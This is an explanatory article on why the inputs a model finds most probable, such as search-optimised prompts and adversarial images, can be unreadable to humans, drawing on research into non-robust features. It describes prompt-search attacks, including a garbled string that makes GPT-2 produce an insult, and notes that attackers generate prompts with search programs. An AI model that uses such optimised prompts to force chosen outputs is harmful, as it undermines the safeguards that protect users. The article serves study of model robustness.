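# Non-robust features in neural text models: why the inputs a model finds most probable can be unreadable to humans

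## What it means for an input to be "most probable"

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and computes a probability for every word that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their replies by using these probabilities to pick one word at a time. A prompt is the text that a person or a program gives the model as input. Most people type a prompt and see what comes out, but a researcher can also fix the output in advance and have a program use the model's probabilities to search for the prompt that makes that output most probable.

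Searches of this kind often end in strings that no person would write. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, started from the request "Describe the star formation process." and had a program look for another prompt that would draw the same answers from Vicuna, a small open model of the time. The program returned this:

> Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect

A reader can pick out "of stars" in the garbled string and perhaps guess the topic, but the rest looks like nonsense. Yet by the measure in that experiment, the string reproduced the effect of the original request more closely than a fluent English paraphrase did.

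One explanation for such strings comes from research on image classifiers, which can rely on "non-robust features". These are patterns that predict the right answer in the data but stop doing so after small changes that people would ignore. Other explanations are that the strings result from the search program or from the way models handle rare pieces of text. Choosing between these explanations requires specifying what "most probable input" means, because the phrase has at least three meanings, which can refer to entirely different texts.

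### How a model assigns a probability to a text

Language models read and write tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Words and Tokens* that no fixed list of words covers all text, because people keep coining new ones, but a fixed list of pieces can spell out anything. A model's list of tokens, called its vocabulary, usually contains tens of thousands of them.

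At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. In an illustration by Jurafsky and Martin, the model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". If "all" comes next, the model computes new probabilities with "all" included in the context, and "the" gets 0.77. The continuation "all the" therefore has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

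Multiplying in this way for every token, from first to last, gives the probability of a whole text:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through the sentence "I want English food" with a very simple model that predicts each word from only the one before it. Its probabilities come from counts of what people typed or said to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. The factors are 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68, the last being the probability that the sentence ends there, and their product is 0.000031. The product is small mainly because "English" rarely followed "want" (0.0011); "Chinese" followed it about six times as often. A modern model uses all the preceding text to predict each word, but it multiplies the probabilities in the same way.

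Products like this shrink quickly, so programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The log-probability of "I want English food" is about −10.4 (natural logarithms, here and below). A long text has a lower probability than a short one almost regardless of content, so raw log-probabilities are a poor way to compare texts of different lengths. Perplexity corrects for length by taking the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. This sentence has five factors, so its perplexity is e^(10.4/5), or about 8, which means the model's average uncertainty was about that of a choice among eight equally likely words. Low perplexity means that the text is predictable to the model.

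None of these numbers measures whether a text is true, or even grammatical. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) distinguishes typical text from correct text, explaining that a high probability means a text resembles what people usually write, and that an ungrammatical text has a small but nonzero probability. The formula that turns a network's internal scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. So all strings that the vocabulary can spell, however garbled, have some probability, and a search program can consider any of them.

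### Three meanings of "most probable input"

Let q stand for the prompt and a for the target, the output text whose probability somebody is measuring or trying to raise.

In this research, the "most probable" input most commonly means the prompt q that makes the target a most probable, which is the q with the highest P(a|q). Statisticians call P(a|q) the likelihood of q, but it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to write q. The likelihoods of different prompts also don't have to add up to one, so a thousand unrelated prompts could each give the target a probability of 0.9. Likelihood alone would give no reason to prefer the readable ones.

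A classifier's confidence in a label is also a likelihood. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, classify sentiment by giving a language model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The label is a, the text to classify is part of q, and the confidence is P(a|q). Image and text classifiers with a fixed set of labels also output the probability of a label given an input. An image that a classifier labels "dog" with 99% confidence is a most probable input in this sense, but it need not look like a real photograph.

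When no target is specified, "most probable" can mean the text q with the highest probability under the model, P(q). This probability is called the prior. Ordinary sentences have a much higher prior than the same words in random order. But the text with the highest prior, called the mode, is often unexpectedly short or repetitive.

The remaining meaning is the one a detective would care about: given that this output appeared, which prompt probably came before it? That is the q with the highest P(q|a), the posterior. Bayes' rule connects it to the other two:

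P(q|a) = P(a|q) × P(q) / P(a)

The divisor P(a) is the same for every candidate prompt, so ranking prompts by their posterior means ranking them by likelihood times prior. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) applies this decomposition to the search for prompts. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) applies it to writing sentences with a required grammatical structure, with a language model supplying the prior and a second model scoring how well each sentence fits the structure. *PTP* (2026) describes an inverse model that skips the multiplication and predicts the prompt directly from a response, working from the prompt's last token back to its first.

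The accuracy of a posterior depends on its prior. Using the model's own P(q) as the prior assumes that prompts come from the same source as ordinary text. This seems a fair approximation for questions that people type, but it is badly wrong for prompts that an attacker has generated with a search program. Anyone trying to trace such a prompt would need a different prior.

### A worked example with invented numbers

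Suppose the target is a short passage on how stars form, and there are three candidate prompts. The figures in this table are invented.

| Candidate prompt | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A readable question about stars | 10⁻¹² | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| A garbled string | 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| A very common short string | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶ |

The garbled string has the highest likelihood, 0.6 against 0.2 for the readable question. The short string has the highest prior by ten orders of magnitude, though it has almost no connection to stars. The readable question has the highest product of likelihood and prior, 2,000 times that of the short string, and therefore the highest posterior. If these were the only three possible prompts, the probability of the readable question given the target would be 99.95%.

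The sizes of the gaps matter more than the order. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, no prompt could have more than five times the readable question's likelihood. The garbled string has three times that likelihood, but its prior is lower by a factor of 10³³. A program that compares only likelihoods leaves out this difference in the prior. Perplexity shows the difference on a more familiar scale. If the readable question has six tokens and the garbled string nine, their perplexities are 100 and 100,000, and the higher perplexity is the same as that of guessing at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

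Real likelihoods can be more lopsided than these. In *Was it Slander?*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2024) looked for prompts that would make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produce the sentence "Your face is ugly". A direct request for an insult gave that sentence a probability that rounds to zero, and the prompt "Your face is pretty." gave it about 0.000006. Their search program found a string beginning "degener Represent beautiful" that gave it 0.391, nearly 70,000 times as much as "Your face is pretty."

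The same work tests how much searching for high likelihood helps recover the original prompt. Skapars and colleagues took 30 exchanges from real chatbot conversations and checked whether each search found any prompt that made the response at least as probable as the original had, and whether it recovered the original itself. The most successful search, which started from a copy of the response, found such a prompt in about 99% of cases, but no search recovered the original. An exact match is a strict test, since a close paraphrase counts as a failure. However, in the most successful search, token overlap with the original prompt also fell from 40 to 37 on a scale of 100 as the likelihoods rose.

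### Comparing whole ranges of answers

In the examples above the target is one fixed text. The star-formation experiment had a broader aim. A model can answer the same request in an enormous number of ways, so each prompt gives rise to a probability distribution over answers, and Melamed and colleagues wanted a second prompt with nearly the same distribution as the first. They measured the gap with the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For an original prompt q₀ and a candidate q it is

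KL = average of [ log P(a|q₀) − log P(a|q) ]

where the average runs over answers that the model generates from q₀. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the candidate makes the original's answers less probable.

KL divergence depends on which model's outputs it is averaged over, so it is not quite a distance. For example, suppose one model gives red, green and blue a probability of one third each, and a second gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.46 when averaged over the second model's outputs and 0.51 when averaged over the first's.

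The first term of the formula does not contain q, so a program that varies q can shrink the divergence only by raising the second term, the average log-likelihood of the answers. The garbled string about stars therefore came from a search for a most probable input in the likelihood sense, with a sample of 100 answers as the target instead of a single answer.

The string's divergence from the original request was 4.4. The experimenters also showed the 100 answers to GPT-4, then a leading model, and asked it for a prompt that could have produced them. Its suggestion, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. Converted back from logarithms, these divergences mean that a typical answer to the original request is about 80 times less probable under the garbled string and about 12 million times less probable under the paraphrase. These factors are less dramatic than they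 sound, because they cover entire answers, in which small differences at each token multiply, and because they count wording as heavily as content. If Vicuna opens its answer one way after "Describe" and another way after "What leads to", the paraphrase's divergence increases even when the astronomy is identical.

### What "unreadable" covers

People call a prompt unreadable for several reasons. It may have no grammar, like this scrambled sentence from Jurafsky and Martin: "on guys all I of notice sidewalk three a sudden standing the". It may have tolerable grammar but no apparent meaning. The same chapter gives an example from a simple model trained on Shakespeare, "This shall forbid it should be branded, if renown made it empty." Or it may contain symbols the reader does not know. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, covers more than 150,000 characters in 168 scripts,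 and the vocabularies of language models draw on many of them. The string about stars combines all of these, with broken words, a run of Cyrillic letters in the middle, and two English words in a sensible order.

The last reason depends on who is reading. Someone who knows only English can't read a well-formed Hindi sentence. Experiments therefore tend to use a numerical measure instead of a human reader. Nando Tezoh and colleagues measure fluency, meaning naturalness as language, by P(q). They use the word "pseudoprompt" for a prompt that has almost no fluency but makes the target at least as probable as the real question does. This measure takes little compute and treats every prompt alike, but it reflects the model's training data more than what a person can understand. With a model trained on plenty of Hindi, the Hindi sentence would count as fluent, but the scrambled English one would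 not, even though most readers could piece it back together in a minute.

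## Non-robust features in image classifiers and in text

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would barely notice the change. For example, a program can adjust the pixels of a lion photograph by invisible amounts so that a network that recognised the lion labels the new picture a library. For some years researchers mostly attributed this to defects in the models, such as overfitting (learning accidents of the training data), or to the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the altered pixels often contain real information about the label, of a kind that people don't use. If the same holds for text, an unreadable prompt could consist of patterns that really predict the target.

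### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions start from a task with two classes, such as cats (y = +1) and dogs (y = −1). A feature f is any function that turns an input x into a number. It might measure how furry the animal is, or something nobody has a name for. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature so that its average over the dataset is 0 and its variance is 1.

A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

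E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

E is the average over labelled examples. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign, so a high average means the feature usually indicates the correct class.

A feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives an attack:

E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

Here δ is a change to the input x, and Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make. For each example, the attacker picks the allowed change that does the most damage. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes this quantity as the feature's correlation with the label while under attack.

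A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, with ρ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every γ from zero upwards. Its average correlation with the label is therefore negative under attack, which means it points more strongly to the wrong class than to the right one. In an invented example, ear shape has an average correlation of 0.8 with the label, and no allowed change can lower it by more than 0.1. Ear shape is robust because at least 0.7 remains under attack. A faint texture in the fur has a correlation of 0.3, which helps with ordinary photographs, but an attacker can lower it by 0.5, to −0.2, so that the texture does harm.

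Whether a feature counts as robust depends on Δ, the set of allowed changes, which people choose. In most of the experiments below, Δ contains all changes up to a Euclidean distance of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The pictures come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each number by only about 0.009.

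The classifier in this framework takes the sign of a weighted sum of its features. Ordinary training increases the weight of any feature that correlates with the label, so it doesn't favour ears over texture. Adversarial training instead trains on the allowed version of each example that has the highest loss, which penalises reliance on texture.

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple mathematical case in which the two classes are clouds of points with the same shape, centred on opposite sides of the origin. The best classifier measures distance relative to the spread of the clouds, so it treats a short step in a direction where they are narrow as a large one. But the attacker's limit is set in straight-line distance. For a given total spread, the attacker does the least damage when the clouds are round, because the two measures of distance then agree. Vulnerability in this case comes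 from a mismatch between the measure that matters for the data and the one people chose. Straight-line distance is at least a tolerable choice for photographs, but text has no obvious equivalent.

### Training on altered images

To test the account, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images but kept the training method the same. They first tried to build a dataset with only robust features. For each training image, they recorded the activity in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Then they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity. They gave the adjusted image the label of the training image it was matched to. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network. They then trained new networks on each dataset and tested them on ordinary photographs, with and without attacks.

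| Training data and method | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, standard training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Images matched to the robust network, standard training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Images matched to the standard network, standard training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the smaller attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. Adversarial training achieves much higher accuracy, but this improvement is hard to explain if the vulnerability comes entirely from the training method.

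The better-known experiment does the reverse and is designed so that only non-robust features predict the label. For each image, the program picks a wrong class, alters the image within the 0.5 limit until a standard network assigns it to that class, and stores it under the wrong label. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. A new network is trained on this dataset alone and then tested on the normal test set of unaltered, correctly labeled photographs.

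The new network scored 63.3% when the wrong classes were random, compared with 10% for guessing. It scored 43.7% when every image in a class had the same wrong label (all cats labeled "deer", all dogs labeled "frog"). On a larger collection of photographs in nine animal groups, the corresponding scores were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The fixed relabelling gives better evidence than the random one, although it leads to a lower score. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) points out that an attack can add a little robust information to the randomly labelled set, for instance by making a dog very slightly cat-shaped. A simple classifier restricted to ten robust features reached 23.5% on the ordinary test after training on the random set, but only 6.8% (worse than guessing) after training on the fixed set. This is expected, because images that look like dogs are always labelled "frog" in the fixed set,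 so a network that learned from visible shapes would call real dogs frogs. The network that Ilyas and colleagues trained on the fixed set gave the shifted label for 16.2% of test images and the correct label for 43.7%. When they used an adversarially trained network to make the alterations, the pattern reversed, with 65.5% shifted labels and 5.8% correct ones.

Useful non-robust features may also explain transfer, the observation that an image altered to fool one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar data probably learn similar features, so altering those features can fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-label set, and the designs that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

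### Bugs or features

The online journal *Distill* published comments on this work, with replies, in August 2019. In one of them, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) showed that a network can learn from mislabelled images without the alterations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, had it label the 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with the wrong labels scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace's explanation is distillation, meaning that the first network's labels pass on what it has learned. In a more extreme version, a network trained only on pictures of clothing, labelled as digits by a digit classifier, recognised 91% of handwritten digits.

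In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept the description but argue that it amounts to their own hypothesis. If the first network labels a horse on grass a "frog", that label passes on the association between green backgrounds and frogs, which is a useful feature. The new network can pass the test only if it has learned something that works on ordinary photographs, however that got into the training set. This seems right, but it means that successful learning can't show whether the information came from the alteration or from the rest of the picture and its label.

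Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) is the comment most damaging to a strong version of the theory. Nakkiran altered images to fool one network while keeping ten others, trained on the same task, on the correct answer. The altered images fooled the chosen network about 99% of the time, but they fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8% or 1.7% of the time, depending on how the limit on the alterations measured size. Standard attacks with the same limits fooled a freshly trained network 52.1% and 82.5% of the time, respectively. Networks also learned nothing useful from Nakkiran's images. In a repeat of the fixed-label experiment, networks trained on them scored below 3% on the ordinary test, compared with 23.7% and 33.2% for networks trained on standard attacks.

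So a program can find adversarial examples without useful features if it searches for them. Nakkiran also built a task with no plausible non-robust features: telling nearly black images from nearly white ones when a tenth of the training labels were wrong. A classifier can solve it using overall brightness, which stays reliable under very large changes to the image. Yet a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer after pixel changes of 0.01. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from features, only that fixing the bugs would not remove the ones that do.

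Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. For any dataset, one can take a robust feature and add a term that is close to zero on every real photograph but that an attacker can make very large. The sum is useful and non-robust by the formulas above, although its fragile part contains no information. Nakkiran therefore calls the definition vacuous. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their framework allows such mixtures but point out that they cannot explain the fixed-label result. An attack would flip only the uninformative term, so the new network would associate the informative part with the wrong label and fail the test. The evidence for non-robust features therefore comes much more from the experiments than from the definition, and a claim about text would need its own experiment.

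*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) narrowed the claim further by testing whether non-robust features help with anything except training on labels. Li and colleagues trained networks on robust or non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, using three methods that need no labels: recognising two versions of one image as the same, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier on top of each network and divided its score by what the same method achieves with ordinary images. The lowest of these ratios across all methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but badly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to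 a training method. Nearly all language models first learn by predicting the next token, so this dependence on training method matters less for transfer between them.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) treat the two kinds of adversarial example as separate weaknesses and try to measure how common each is. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If an alteration also changes the copies' average output, it probably involves features of the data. If that output barely changes, they call the alteration an adversarial bug. With the smallest changes they tried (1/255 of the pixel range), about half of the successful attacks on a standard network barely changed the copies' output. At 8/255, the share was 0.1%. Attacks seem to use features when larger changes are allowed, which suggests that a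 search free to change every token could find them too.

The two kinds of adversarial image also respond differently to random disturbance. Crawford and colleagues applied the flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts they had used in training. Standard adversarial images kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Bugs made with Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and mostly went back to the correct label. Training networks to be less sensitive to small changes in their own weights removed many of the bugs, but left the features as easy to manipulate as before. Crawford and colleagues expect real cases to lie on a spectrum between the two kinds. They assume in their measure that copies of a network learn much the same thing.

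Superposition is one proposal for how a network stores fragile features. The network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, so changing one feature disturbs others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think this might be the main cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and that it complements the older explanations. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects superposition to non-robust features using a tiny network that represents 100 features in 20 dimensions. Elimadi made 30 features strong and 70 weak, and adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. This is not very surprising, because the weak features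 were thirty times smaller and an attack of fixed size would swamp them first.

### Unrecognisable images

All the pictures so far, except some of the matched ones, still look like photographs. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that are more like unreadable prompts. Their program kept the highest-scoring image found so far for each class, made random changes to images from this collection, and replaced an old image whenever a new one scored higher. It did not start from a photograph or limit the size of the change. In the terms used for prompts, it searched for the image with the highest likelihood and ignored the prior.

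The program needed fewer than 50 rounds to produce static-like images that a handwritten-digit network classified with 99.99% confidence. A network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes was harder to fool. After 20,000 rounds of changing individual pixels, the median confidence was about 22%, though 45 classes had images above 99%. Nguyen and colleagues then switched to a drawing method that favours symmetry and repetition, which raised the median to 88% in 5,000 rounds. Most of the images still looked like abstract patterns.

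Those patterns were related to their labels. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Somebody who knew the label could often see the connection, but would not have guessed the label from the image. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the program only has to produce whatever distinguishes a class from the others, and can leave out everything else that a real example would have. Some images also fooled a second network with over 99.99% confidence, while others worked only on the network that the program had used. The program may therefore have exploited both features that are useful for classification and flaws specific to one network.

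The definition of a non-robust feature does not strictly cover these images, because it measures usefulness as an average over real data and these abstract patterns are not real data. Ilyas and colleagues tested a similar case in a version of their matching experiment. They started with random noise instead of a photograph and adjusted it to match the hidden activity that an original picture produced in a standard network. The results did not resemble the original pictures, yet a new network trained on them classified 45.6% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they used an adversarially trained network for the matching instead, the noise turned into recognisable pictures, and a new network trained on those scored 84.1%.

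This is probably the best reason to take the features account of unreadable prompts seriously. Images that people can't recognise contained enough information to teach a new network about real photographs. The same search, from the same kind of starting point, produced recognisable or unrecognisable images depending on the network they were matched to. The analogy with prompts is imperfect, though, because each noise image had to reproduce the network's whole internal response to one photograph, which is a much richer target than a high probability for one label.

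### What counts as a small change to a text

A pixel can become one per cent brighter, but a token can't become one per cent different. Text has no invisible changes (apart from tricks with invisible characters), so Δ has to be a list of alternative texts that people would accept as equivalent. With x′ for an alternative text, the condition for a robustly useful feature becomes:

E[ min over x′ in Δ(x) of y · f(x′) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

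For prompts, y could be +1 when the target followed the prompt in the data and −1 when other text did. Several choices of Δ are possible, but none is as natural as a small distance between images.

| Allowed change | "The plot is excellent" becomes | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | "The plot is superb" | Few synonyms fit every context |
| Typing errors | "The plot is excelent" | The misspelt word may split into quite different tokens |
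| Any swap of a few tokens | "The plot is dreadful" | One token can reverse the meaning |
| Word order | "Excellent the plot is" | Order sometimes decides who did what to whom |

Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes to the input are allowed. For example, reordering the words in a film review doesn't affect a feature that counts the word "excellent", just as it doesn't affect the answers of some text classifiers, but replacing the word with a synonym or mistyping it does. If those changes are allowed, the feature might well count as non-robust, even though readers understand it.

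Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". Inferring incomprehensibility from brittleness is reasonable for images, since a change too small to see can only destroy patterns that are themselves hard to see. But in text, a readable word can be brittle, so finding that a text classifier relies on brittle features is only weak evidence that it relies on unreadable ones.

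Most work on adversarial text concerns readable sentences with a few changed words. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, made a direct attempt to remove non-robust features from text classifiers. They added a narrow layer between BERT, a language model from 2018, and the part that chooses the label. During training they minimised

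classification loss + β × KL[ P(T|X) ‖ Q(T) ]

where X is the input text, T is the output of the narrow layer and Q(T) is a reference distribution that doesn't depend on the particular text. The KL term, the same divergence as in the comparison of prompts, grows with the amount of information about the text that passes through the layer. A larger β forces the layer to discard more. The hope is that it keeps what the task needs and discards the fragile remainder.

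Zhang and colleagues then attacked the classifiers with programs that replace words with synonyms or change their spelling, usually in at most 15% of the words. Under one synonym attack, the new classifiers were more accurate than the standard ones on sentences from film reviews (37.6% versus 25.3%), news topics (68.6% versus 9.1%) and full-length reviews (52.2% versus 0.8%). With no limit on the number of changed words, accuracy on the review sentences was 21.1% versus 5.6%. In one example, the standard classifier relied heavily on "perhaps" and "the", while the new one gave more weight to "joyless".

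The method clearly helps, but it is less clear that it works by removing non-robust features. The word "perhaps" is a useful but fragile feature if it is more common in lukewarm reviews; otherwise, the classifier's reliance on it was a bug. Zhang and colleagues never trained a classifier on the discarded information alone, the test that distinguished these cases for images. Accuracy on unaltered text hardly changed (from 93.2% to 93.3% on review sentences), whereas adversarial training on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy on unaltered images by over four percentage points. This suggests that the information the narrow layer discarded was either redundant or not useful to begin with.

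### Three predictions for unreadable prompts

A wholly unreadable prompt differs from a review with a swapped synonym because it has no agreed meaning for a change to preserve. It is therefore unclear which texts belong in Δ. If Δ included all gibberish because people treat it alike, it would contain almost every garbled string, and practically no feature could count as robust. The prompt also lies far from the ordinary text over which usefulness is averaged. Extending the account to such prompts requires assuming that features learned from ordinary text still drive the model's output when they appear in a jumble. The noise images make this assumption plausible for vision. For text, it leads to three predictions that experimenters can check on language models.

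Models trained on similar text should learn similar features, so if unreadable prompts work through those features, a prompt that raises the probability of a target in one model should raise it in others. If this features account is wrong, we would expect transfer rates like those of Nakkiran's bugs, around 1%. A failure to transfer would therefore be fairly strong evidence against the account. Successful transfer would be weaker evidence for it, since a garbled prompt may contain ordinary words. The string about star formation included "of stars", which any model that knows English could use. A careful test would remove such words first, or measure how much of the effect they produce alone.

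**Models should be able to learn from unreadable prompts.** An experimenter could pair unreadable prompts with their targets, train a new model on the pairs, and test it on readable prompts. Stray readable words in the training prompts would raise Goh's leakage problem again. The fixed-label design suggests a remedy. The experimenter could start with a readable request for one thing and alter it until the model produces another, so that any surviving words point to the wrong answer. Wallace's objection also applies, because the targets themselves pass information to the new model. A comparison with prompts that work on only one model would help separate the prompts' contribution from that of the targets.

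The definition implies that small changes should break non-robust features only if somebody chooses the changes to do damage, because the formula takes the minimum over Δ. In the experiments of Crawford and colleagues, images that used features mostly survived random disturbance, and the bugs did not. So if replacing a random token ruins an unreadable prompt, that may point to a bug more than to a non-robust feature, despite what the word "non-robust" suggests. The comparison with images is imperfect, though, because the image networks were trained with the same flips and crops, while language models get no comparable training with random token swaps. Also, one token in a nine-token prompt is 11% of the input, which is not a small change by the standards of the image experiments.

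## Text on which models stay confident and people do not

Researchers studied text counterparts to unrecognisable images years before anyone searched for garbled chatbot prompts. In these experiments, a model and a group of people judge the same odd text, so the experimenters can measure how much their judgments differ. Most of the models are classifiers from 2021 or earlier, and the results are best read as history, but the explanation for them is still relevant to unreadable prompts.

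### Deleting words until almost nothing is left

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, made odd text by deletion. They defined the importance of a word as the confidence the model loses when that word is missing:

importance of xᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x without xᵢ)

Here x is the input and y is the label the model predicts for the full input. Their method, which they call input reduction, deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the remaining words, and repeats this as long as the prediction stays the same.

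In one example, a model had to answer the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Nikola Tesla. John Jacob Astor had invested the money in a lighting system, but Tesla spent it on his "Colorado Springs experiments". A program cut the question down to the single word "did", removing the keywords one would expect it to keep. The model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

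In another example, the paragraph says where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The program deleted "Broncos" first. Nobody could then tell which team the question was about, yet the model's confidence in where the answer starts rose from 0.90 to 0.92. It was still 0.93 when the question had been cut to "Where did practice Super?" and dropped to 0.40 only when it was cut to "did practice Super?"

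Feng and colleagues used three tasks: questions about a paragraph, questions about a picture, and inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. They shortened only the question or the second sentence, leaving an average of 1.5 to 2.3 words, depending on the task. For each task, they then showed crowd workers 200 examples that the model had got right, some in full and some reduced.

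| Task | People, full text | People, reduced text |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Questions about a picture | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| Inference: follows | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Inference: contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| Inference: neither | 55.4 | 52.7 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for the paragraph questions, which allow partial credit for overlapping words. Workers chose the reduced text about as often as one with the same number of words deleted at random.

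The model scores perfectly on the reduced text only because the program stops before the prediction changes. The rest of the input also helps, since a paragraph about how Tesla spent some money probably has one obvious answer, whatever the question. This doesn't explain every case, however. In an example from the inference task, the first sentence described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the program cut the second to "dancing". A person would say that the second follows from the first, but the model kept its original answer, "contradiction", with a confidence of 0.71.

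A second network with a different design gave reduced inference sentences the same label 81.3% of the time, so the cause is probably not specific to one network. Both networks learned from the same kind of data, in which the wording of the second sentence alone often reveals the label.

### Shuffled and sorted sentences

Deletion removes most of the words, whereas shuffling keeps them all and destroys the grammar. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tested both kinds of damage, mainly on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. In one inference example the second sentence was "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past." RoBERTa judged with a probability of 0.99 that it followed from the first. Gupta and colleagues then sorted its words alphabetically:

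> back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the .

The probability was still 0.97. Across the whole inference dataset, sorting the second sentence left the prediction unchanged in 79% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing, and the average confidence was about 95%. For shuffled sentences from film reviews, the prediction stayed the same 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

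Crowd workers called about 94% of the sorted, reversed and shuffled sentences incomprehensible, compared with 8% of the unaltered ones. Other workers tried the inference task on text damaged in nine ways, including having half its words deleted or replaced. They chose the correct label 35% of the time, down from 77% on the original text.

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled both sentences of each pair 100 times, moving every word to a new position each time. When RoBERTa had labelled the original pair correctly, it also labelled 71% of the shuffles correctly on average, and it put most of the probability on one of the three labels. The paper's best-known result is that RoBERTa labelled at least one shuffle correctly for 98.7% of the pairs. This is weaker evidence, because a program that guessed among three labels would almost certainly be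 right at least once in 100 tries.

Two experts in the task labelled 200 of these shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. Sinha and colleagues had selected these pairs because RoBERTa labelled them all correctly. A fairer comparison uses only the pairs that RoBERTa had also got right before the shuffling. The experts scored 65% and 41% on those, while RoBERTa scored 71% on unselected shuffles of similar pairs. The better expert was not far behind, and "meaningless" is too strong a word for some shuffled text, since a reader who sees "boats", "bars" and "restaurants" in both halves of a pair can make a decent guess.

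Gupta and colleagues also trained RoBERTa only on shuffled text and tested it on ordinary text. It scored 84.6% on natural language inference, compared with 87.3% after normal training, and 92.0% on film reviews, compared with 94.0%. The labels were correct and the words were intact, so the model could learn which words go with which label. These are useful features that people can read, so the result has a simpler explanation than the similar experiments in which networks learned from altered images.

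### Why a classifier has no reason to be unsure

People can answer that a jumble of words is not a sentence. A classifier's outputs only compare the labels it has, and training adjusts them to minimise

loss = average of −log P(y | x) over the labelled training examples

Ordinary training averages the loss over well-formed text only, so changing the classifier's output on gibberish, and nothing else, would not change the loss. The classifier's confidence on gibberish is therefore a by-product of what it learned from real sentences.

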